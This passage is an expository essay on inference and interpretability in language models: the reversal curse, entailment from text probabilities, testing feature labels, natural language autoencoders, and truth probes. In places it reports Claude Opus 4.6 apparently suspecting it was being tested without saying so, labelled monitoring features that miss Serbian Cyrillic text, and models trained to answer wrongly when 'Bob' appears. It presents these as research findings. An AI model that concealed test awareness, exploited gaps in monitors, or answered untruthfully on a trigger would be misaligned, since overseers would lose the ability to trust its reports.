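*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a test closer to "is warmer than". Each prompt gives comparisons between pairs of items from an ordering of twenty. The test has four conditions, with 1,000 examples each. In one, the comparisons agree with common knowledge (a sea turtle is smaller than a stage), and in another they contradict it (a pill is larger than a tomato). A third uses meaningless strings, and the fourth shuffles the relations among real items. A program that applied the transitivity rule would do equally well in all four, so any difference between a model's scores would show how much it relies on what it knows about the items.

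The same research found transitive inference in small networks that had learned an order in their weights, and the result held across ten training runs. These networks also showed a distance effect: they compared items better when the items were further apart in the order. This effect makes sense if each item has a position on something like a scale, as in the analysis of "warmer" in terms of temperature. It would be odd if the networks worked by chaining neighbouring comparisons together, because distant items need a longer chain.

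A network can also learn from texts that write out the intermediate steps of an inference. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) trained networks on orderings of nine items, giving them the eight comparisons between neighbours in shuffled order. To compare the fourth item with the second, the version with written steps first states that the third ranks above the fourth and below the second. The questions leave out the top and bottom items, which a network could rank correctly without combining any premises. The top item, for example, wins the only comparison that mentions it.

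### The reversal curse

In the best-known failure of inference in language models, a model trained on "A is B" often could not infer that B is A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported this in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. Each group had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. They then asked the model new questions in both directions.

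| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better. Including other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences are reversible, didn't help either.

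GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they took the pairs it had produced and asked for each parent's child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training had the same difficulty.

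These models had stored facts much as one half of a bilingual dictionary stores translations. A reader can look up "canary" in the English–German half and find *Kanarienvogel*, but a reader who has only the German word needs the other half. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director…" makes the description more probable after the name. It never requires the model to produce the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training therefore attaches the description to the model's representation of Daphne Barrington but doesn't link its representation of the film to her.

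The models could make this inference only when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3 models of four sizes then reversed the invented facts correctly 97% to 100% of the time. A language model can compare the words of a question with every earlier word in the prompt, so it can find the description and then the name beside it.

A sentence's form does not show whether it is reversible. "Canaries are birds" does not imply that birds are canaries, so a model that reversed every sentence with "is" or "are" would draw false conclusions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success using a relation R and its converse R⁻¹, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". After learning that A has relation R to B, the model should be able to identify A when given B and R⁻¹.

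### Missing meaning or word order?

A model that has read "Tom is the father of Ben", but nothing about whose son Ben is, might fail to infer that Ben is Tom's son. It might not have learned how the two relations are connected, or it might only be able to recall words in the order it learned them. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on facts about invented families.

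| Question | Needs the converse relation? | Keeps the order Tom, Ben? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of Tom? | Yes | Yes | Above 95% |
| Who is the father of Ben? | No | No | About 50% |

The model did better on the question that requires inference than on the one that requires only recall. This is strong evidence that word order caused the failures in these models. The gap nearly disappeared when the training texts gave people's jobs in both orders. It was also very small in a diffusion model, which does not generate text from left to right.

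In the invented families, fathers had only sons, so the rule these models learned doesn't quite hold in English, where a father's child may be a daughter. A network trained on such texts cannot determine whether having only sons is part of the meaning of "father" or a fact about the families. The same distinction made Bar-Hillel's meaning rules hard to identify.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on names that were not in the training data, by putting "A is the father of B" in the prompt and asking the models to complete "B is the son of". With 10,000 training families and ten differently worded paragraphs about each, the models were right 95% of the time, but with one paragraph per family they were right only 13.5% of the time. Variety of wording mattered as well as the number of examples. The high score is weaker evidence of a general rule than it seems, because a model could answer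 with the other name in the prompt.

The models had more trouble combining two facts, as in the rule that if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is C's grandfather. Accuracy on this rule was near zero with 50,000 training families and rose to 47.6% with 100,000. If such a prompt names only three people, guessing at random between the two who are not in the question would also be right about half the time.

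### Remedies that add a second entry

One way to fix the reversal curse is to train the model on the reversed fact as well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from its training sentences, including their reversals, and added this text to the training set. Their method raised accuracy on Berglund's questions about celebrities from near zero to almost the level the model reached when the facts were in the prompt.

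Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two of them. One trains a model to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other keeps ordinary next-word prediction but shows the model each sentence twice, first with some words hidden and then complete. Models given only ordinary training scored close to zero on reversed questions.

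| Test | Filling in hidden words | Next-word prediction with hidden-word copies |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons in nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

All of these scores fell to zero when the experimenters never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The model has to be trained to produce A from B before it can do so.

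Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the repaired models' activations and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. If the models had learned one representation that worked in both directions, the two sets of activations should have been close together, or at least connected in a regular way. In the models trained on hidden-word copies, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. Some distance is expected because the two questions have different answers, and the classifier might have missed a more complicated connection. Still, the results suggest that the models learned the reversed facts separately, instead of learning to use the original facts in both directions.

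One of Carnap's meaning postulates, a formula connecting "buys" and "sells", would cover every transaction, including any that a program learns about later. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) may come closer to this. By changing only the fine-tuning data, the researchers got a model with a billion weights to answer half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. They also proved that even a single-layer network can learn to reverse facts this way. A 50% success rate is still far below what a postulate would give.

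### Entailment from sentence probabilities

All these experiments test particular inferences. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked whether the probabilities of texts could reveal every case in which one sentence entails another. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every possible situation in which x is true. They define an ideal language model as one that assigns every text its exact probability.

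The first case assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Then x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx).

Suppose half the speakers are looking at a canary and half at a sparrow. Those looking at the canary say "It's a canary" half the time and "It's a bird" the other half. Those looking at the sparrow do the same with "It's a sparrow" and "It's a bird". It doesn't matter here when they stop talking.

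| First two sentences | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canary, bird | ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 |
| Canary, canary | ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 |
| Bird, canary | ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 |
| Bird, bird | 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so "It's a canary" entails "It's a bird". The last two differ, so the entailment does not hold in the other direction. The formula correctly detects hyponymy using only what people say about birds.

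Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random. The main theorem uses a more realistic model based on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. A speaker with beliefs w produces a text z with a probability proportional to

exp(αI(z; w) − c(z))

I(z; w) is the amount that the text tells a listener about w, c(z) is the cost of producing it, such as its length, and α is the weight the speaker gives to being informative. The costs of sentences add up. The listener takes in everything at once, so repeating a sentence, or stating something that already follows from it, conveys no information. The texts come from many speakers with different beliefs. If $ marks the end of a text, the theorem says that x entails y if and only if

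p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Each side is the ratio of the chance of adding y to the chance of stopping. If x entails y, adding y to x is as uninformative as repeating y, so both ratios depend only on the penalty for adding y. If that penalty is 3 and stopping has none, both ratios are e⁻³, or about 0.05.

The theorem needed a correction because the two sides of its equation can be equal, or nearly equal, even when y almost contradicts x. This can happen because the equation averages over speakers with different beliefs, so a few speakers who find y very informative can balance many who believe it is false. Entailment still guarantees that the two sides are equal, but we can infer entailment from equality only if we can exclude such pairs.

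Because the theorem uses speakers' beliefs, we also cannot use the probabilities of text to separate what words mean from what everyone believes. If all the speakers believed that ravens are black, "It's a raven" would appear to entail "It's black", just as "It's a canary" entails "It's a bird".

Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences is also impractical. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated that this would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, because people rarely say the same thing twice in a row.

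### A test that works backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the formula on real models, including several sizes of GPT-2 and Llama. They took logarithms to turn it into a score:

Ê(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

In theory, the score should be zero when x entails y and higher when y adds something new. On four general collections of sentence pairs, the score distinguished entailment from its absence better than chance, but pairs with an entailment had higher scores, not lower ones. Models that were better at predicting text showed this reversed pattern more clearly. For sentences that tested "and" and "or", however, the theoretical direction worked better.

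The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched several kinds of text for sentences implied by the five before them, and found rates from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They estimate that Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer's statement that some oysters were disappointing after a long complaint about them.

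Assuming that listeners sometimes miss things did not explain the reversed direction. A better candidate is that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to state and understand, so speakers often add the conclusion even though it contains nothing new. This account does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.

The experiment supports the theorem's general idea, since the models' probabilities carry information about entailment. It gives less support to the formula as a way of discovering entailments, because the researchers needed sentence pairs that people had already labelled to know which direction to use.

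### Replacing Texas with California

A model's probabilities and answers show which conclusions it reaches, but not which internal representations it uses to reach them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could reach the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have learned to say "Austin" directly after questions about Dallas and capitals.

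The researchers traced how features contributed to one another and found a "Texas" feature that became active before the model answered. When they suppressed it and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the question, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the change.

The Dallas experiment is better evidence of an inference than making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up a feature. After the Texas features were replaced with California ones, the model gave the answer that follows from California instead of just talking about California, so the features work as a replaceable premise.

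*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that Lindsey and colleagues found the features in a second network, which they had trained to imitate Claude's computations with parts that are easier to inspect. Claude may not divide its work in the same way. But the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself. If the second network had badly misdescribed Claude's computation, changing the features would probably not have had the predicted effect.

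For philosophers who identify meaning with inferential role, the experiment shows only part of the role of "Texas". It does not show, for example, whether the same feature helps the model conclude that Dallas is in the United States. The reversal curse is a reason to check each inference separately, because a model that gets from Texas to Austin may not get from Austin to Texas. The inference from Texas to Austin depends on geography, so it is not one of Bar-Hillel's. Someone who thought Houston was the capital of Texas would be wrong about Texas without misunderstanding the word.

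*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) notes that some theories of representation require a feature to affect what the model does, as well as correlate with what it represents. The "Texas" feature meets this requirement, at least for the question about Dallas.

But two features could have the same causal role and refer to different things. Suppose Putnam's Twin Earth has its own Texas, with its own Dallas and Austin, and its people have written exactly the same texts as we have. A model trained there in the same way would have the same feature, and the same intervention would change "Austin" to "Sacramento". If that model's feature refers to a place at all, it presumably refers to their Texas and not ours. We can't detect this difference by intervening, because the intervention changes only the model's processing between the question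 and the answer.

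## Testing whether a feature's label is correct

Most doubts about a feature's label are more ordinary than the one about Twin Earth, and experiments can settle many of them. For example, the label "canary" could be wrong in at least four ways.

| Problem with the label "canary" | What the feature might do | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Respond to canaries only in poems | Write many kinds of text about canaries and see which ones activate it |
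| Too narrow | Respond to goldfinches as well | Use the label to predict the feature's activity on a wide sample of texts |
| Names a correlate | Respond to birdcages | Try canaries without cages, and cages without canaries |
| Names the trigger but not the effect | Respond to canaries, but make the model write about coal mines | Raise or lower the feature's activity and read the output |

Researchers use two rates to compare a label with a feature's activity. Suppose a feature is labeled "canaries" and 50 of 1,000 texts are about canaries. The feature is active on 40 texts, 36 of which are about canaries. Its specificity, the share of active cases that fit the label, is 36/40, or 90%. Its sensitivity, the share of fitting cases that activate it, is 36/50, or 72%. A label that is too narrow lowers specificity, and one that is too broad lowers sensitivity. If canaries and cages nearly always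 occur together in the sample, the label "canaries" can score well on both rates even if the feature responds to cages.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

To test the label "Golden Gate Bridge" for specificity, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of the feature and had Claude 3 Opus grade the text around each one from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The feature responded most strongly to texts that all fit the label well. It also responded more weakly to text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

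*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", because most of the feature's activations are on unrelated text. Templeton and colleagues are less worried about weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. The two views partly reflect different ways of counting. Suppose a feature is active on ten passages, with strength 1 on six unrelated ones and strength 10 on four about the bridge. The label fits 40% of the passages but 87% of the total activity. Counting by strength is reasonable for predicting what the model will write, but it could hide ways that other parts of the model use the weak activity.

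Templeton and colleagues did not test the rival labels "bridge" and "famous landmark" separately, so the evidence against those labels is indirect. Web text mentions other bridges far more often than the Golden Gate Bridge. If the feature stood for bridges in general, many of its strong activations should have been on other bridges, and those would have received lower grades. The same reasoning counts against "famous landmark". This reasoning applies only to strong activations, and a broader label might fit the weak ones better.

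The check on sensitivity was smaller. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activity of any feature each time. This is good evidence against a label about English spelling, but it doesn't help rule out "bridge" or "landmark", because each sentence describes something that is both.

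Interventions give more support to the specific label. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, not as another bridge or monument. But that is far outside the model's normal operating range. Holding a transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum also made the model mention a bridge, so an output about bridges is weak evidence for any one label.

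For a different feature, the same researchers did test rival labels. The feature became active on a Python program that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It ignored "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to division by zero, which involves no misspelling. The researchers settled on the label "code error" and then tested how the feature affected the model's output. Raising the feature's activation made the model report an error in a correct program, and lowering it made the model give the output a faulty program would have had without its mistake. This is better than grading activations against a single label, because each example fit one candidate label but not another.

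### Writing new texts from a label

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test labels by asking a language model to write texts that fit them and then measuring the feature's activity on those texts. In two of their cases, a text written to fit a plausible label did not activate the feature.

| Highest activity on record | Label | Activity on a text written from it |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6 | Web development or programming instructions | 0 |
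| 80.6 | The Dart programming language and its core library | 135.5 |
| 3.0 | Third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | 0 |
| 3.0 | Film titles containing the word "Hates" | 12.4 |

The labels that failed came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and GPT-5 wrote the one about verbs. "Hates" is a third-person verb, so the label fits it, but the label also covers thousands of other verbs to which the feature may not respond. Someone who checked the label only against the examples that activate the feature most strongly would find nothing wrong.

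He and colleagues used the test to train a better label writer, which learned to prefer labels whose texts activated the feature. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, its labels scored 54.5% on the test, compared with 27.8% for Neuronpedia's default labels. One weakness is that the training rewards a label for the highest activity that any of its texts produces, so a label can score well by listing words that activate the feature. The full label for the Dart feature names a particular file and several programming terms, and the text written from it repeats nearly all of them. A high score shows that something in the label activates the feature, but it doesn't show what else would activate it.

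When a text written from a label fails to activate the feature, the label may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the request made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

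They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared them with the originals without knowing where they came from. These raters judged that 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

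Only about 6% of the well-labelled features were this insensitive, so the result doesn't discredit labels in general. But Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when their own examples were shortened. For the largest autoencoders, this removed 79% of features, and those left were probably simpler than average. Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew. Feature absorption is one known cause. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short".

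### Serbian in two scripts

An inspector might rely on a feature labelled "violent content" to monitor a model in every language its users write. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used Serbian to test whether labels justify this reliance. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. A difference in a feature's response to the two versions of a text therefore can't come from the meaning, wording or grammar.

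Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations of news, travel and children's educational texts. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. The main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with published autoencoders of 16,384 features for each layer.

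The first result favours the view that features respond to meaning. Karne measured the overlap between the features active at the end of two sentences by dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. For an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which have different words and letters, the overlap averaged 0.39 across the layers and peaked at 0.57. Unrelated English and Russian sentences had an average overlap of 0.13. The same Serbian sentence written in two scripts had an overlap of 0.73.

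Karne then selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic rather than a language or particular wording. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often the features were inactive on those versions.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
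|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian sentences 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as they missed English paraphrases. They missed sentences in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as sentences in Latin script, although at layer 16 there was almost no difference. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Cyrillic one. Sometimes the reverse happened, and a feature for "diseases and conditions" missed only the Latin version. The labels don't mention language or script, so a reader of the catalogue can't tell from them that these failures occur.

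The figure of four times may be inflated, because Karne chose features that responded to the English originals and the Russian paraphrases, which favours the other English and Russian versions over Serbian. The features missed Serbian about twice as often as Russian. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature counted as missing may have been active earlier. Neither problem explains the difference between the two Serbian scripts, because Karne used no Serbian to choose the features and both versions have the same words in the same order. In Cyrillic, the model may have represented the content with another feature, but someone watching only the labelled feature would still have missed it.

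The order of the miss rates matches how much text of each kind the web contains. About 40% to 45% of pages are in English, 6% to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian, and most Serbian text online is in Latin script. The amount of training text is therefore a plausible explanation for the order, but it is untested because Karne did not measure what Gemma had trained on.

Whether "Olympic athletes" is a wrong label depends on what determines the feature's content. If a feature represents whatever it responds to, the label is too broad, and one such as "Olympic athletes, mainly in common languages" would be better. If training gave the feature the function of tracking Olympic athletes, the label is correct and the feature fails to perform that function in Cyrillic. This is the disjunction problem in reverse, with missed cases instead of false alarms. Sensitivity tests reveal the mismatch,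 but they do not show whether the label or the feature is wrong.

### Triggers and effects

A label written from a feature's strongest examples describes what activates the feature. He et al. separately score how well a label predicts the feature's effect on the model's output. In Gemma 2 9B, activation scores stayed above 80% in the later layers they tested, while effect scores kept falling and were lowest near the output. A label can therefore accurately describe what activates a late-layer feature but poorly predict what changing that feature will do.

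A feature's label may also leave out a role the feature has in a particular task. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had language models grade 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In Gemma 3, they found 140 features whose activity differed between summaries that experts had rated highly and ones they had rated poorly. Of these, 36 had labels about numbers and 21 about code. Only a few labels, such as "errors and mistakes", were clearly related to judging a text.

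Yet these features carried a good deal of information about quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is chance, Gemma's own grades for fluency scored −0.42. A simple classifier that used 42 of the features scored 0.56. Part of the gain came from learning how the experts used the rating scale, since a classifier that used only the probabilities Gemma gave to each grade scored 0.38.

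The labels about numbers may be correct but incomplete. Haldar and colleagues recorded the features just before the model produced a grade from 1 to 5, so some of them may help produce a number. Neuronpedia's labels describe how features behave on general web text, which may not show what they do when the model is judging a summary. The classifier doesn't show this either, because a feature can predict the experts' ratings without affecting the model's grade. Intervening on a feature could test whether it affects the grade.

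### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a whole activation into English and back instead of giving each feature a fixed label. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, uses the description to approximate the original activation.

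Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which introduced the method to the public, explains why training uses reconstruction. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check directly whether a description of it is accurate. Training therefore rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

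FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many cases. A system that always output the average activation would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1.

At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation. The initial training is what makes the output readable English, since the formula doesn't require it, and a penalty for moving away from that style helps to keep it readable.

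The two copies could have developed a private code in which English words stood for something else. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, many of the statements were false. When the model was processing a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser generated the false statement that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. Statements about a text's general theme were more often correct than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

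### Identifying a state without describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. In their example, the description is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

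They compare this with Kripke's point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning. A certain stick in Paris once fixed the length of a metre, but "metre" does not mean "the length of that stick". Similarly, a description may pick out an activation (the vehicle) but be wrong about its content or what it does.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, which is some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing a false claim related to the text also did more harm than removing an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the activation. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, and true claims about the text tend to be close to the activation. The experiment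 therefore provides no evidence on claims about what the model was doing.

The argument is correct about the score, but the developers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses, and they test them by other methods in their case studies.

- Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.
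- The model ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method that traces the influence of features confirmed this.
- The model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the rhyme changed accordingly.

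In another test, the instructions offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applying the difference made it give odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the result is better evidence of a connection with the model's decision than the mouse rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept the connection but point out that the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, all of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

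Labels are often hardest to check independently in the cases where people most want to check them. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Nobody can observe the suspicion itself, so the researchers varied things that should affect it. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured suspicion, and adding a vector associated with being tested raised it. As Šekrst and Geld note, a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same results. As with canaries and cages, one could separate the two possibilities by giving the model artificial-looking requests with good evidence that they come from real users, and realistic ones with good evidence of a test.

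Šekrst and Geld recommend that researchers keep published claims about what a state does separate from the words that identify it, and mark those claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They suggest testing the claims with the couplet method. If changing a claim does not affect the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for the claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can apply the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

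### Does a "truth" direction track truth?

The label "truth" is harder to test than the bridge label, because researchers have to rely on what people believe when they collect examples of true statements. A direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" might track truth, what most people believe, or what a well-informed writer would assert, since all three sort simple examples the same way.

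In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without marking any statements as true. They turned each question into two statements, x⁺ for the answer "yes" and x⁻ for "no". A probe gave each statement a number p between 0 and 1, and training made this quantity small:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

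The first term penalizes pairs of numbers that don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalizes outputs of 0.5 for everything. With p(x⁺) = 0.95 and p(x⁻) = 0.05, the two terms total 0.0025, whereas they total 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5. On average, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

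But many properties other than truth satisfy the formula. If Alice has a firm opinion on every question, "Alice would agree" is also true of exactly one statement in each pair. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this point in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They also added the opinion of a character called Alice to the questions, and found that the probes often learned to predict her opinion instead of the right answer.

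Other researchers do mark the statements as true or false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found directions that separated true statements from false ones and carried over to new topics. Moving activations along such a direction could make the model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false. The direction did not simply track how probable a sentence was as text. For example, "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'floor'" is true, but few people would ever write it. But because the statements were simple and uncontroversial, Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not distinguish truth from common belief.

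In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed another problem. Probes trained on plain statements often failed on the same statements with "not" added, when a probe that tracked truth should have reversed its answer. Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separates true from false statements, negated or not, and another whose relation to truth reverses for negated statements. A probe trained only on plain statements can pick up a mixture of the two. Training on both kinds of statement avoids this, and the resulting classifier was about 94% accurate.

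Researchers can also separate truth from what a particular speaker would assert. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could often recover the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between its performance with a truthful speaker and the models' untruthful answers. These models seem to represent the right answer separately from the answer they are about to give.

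*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, studies one possible reason why a model trained on text would represent truth. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. A very small network trained on such text developed a direction for truth. But the explanation works equally well for agreement with reliable sources. A model could use that agreement to predict whether the rest of a text will agree with those sources, and it would succeed even where they were wrong.

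Current experiments therefore give good reason to reject "probable text" and "what this speaker would say" as labels for the best of these directions. They give much less reason to prefer "true" to "what well-informed people would assert". Arithmetic with large numbers helps a little, because a sum that nobody has written down has a correct answer but no popular one. However, a careful person would still assert the correct answer. To separate the two labels, researchers would need statements that well-informed people got wrong but that a model could get right from evidence in its training text. Anyone who used a truth direction to check a model's answer to a question beyond human experts would need the direction to track truth rather than what well-informed people would assert.
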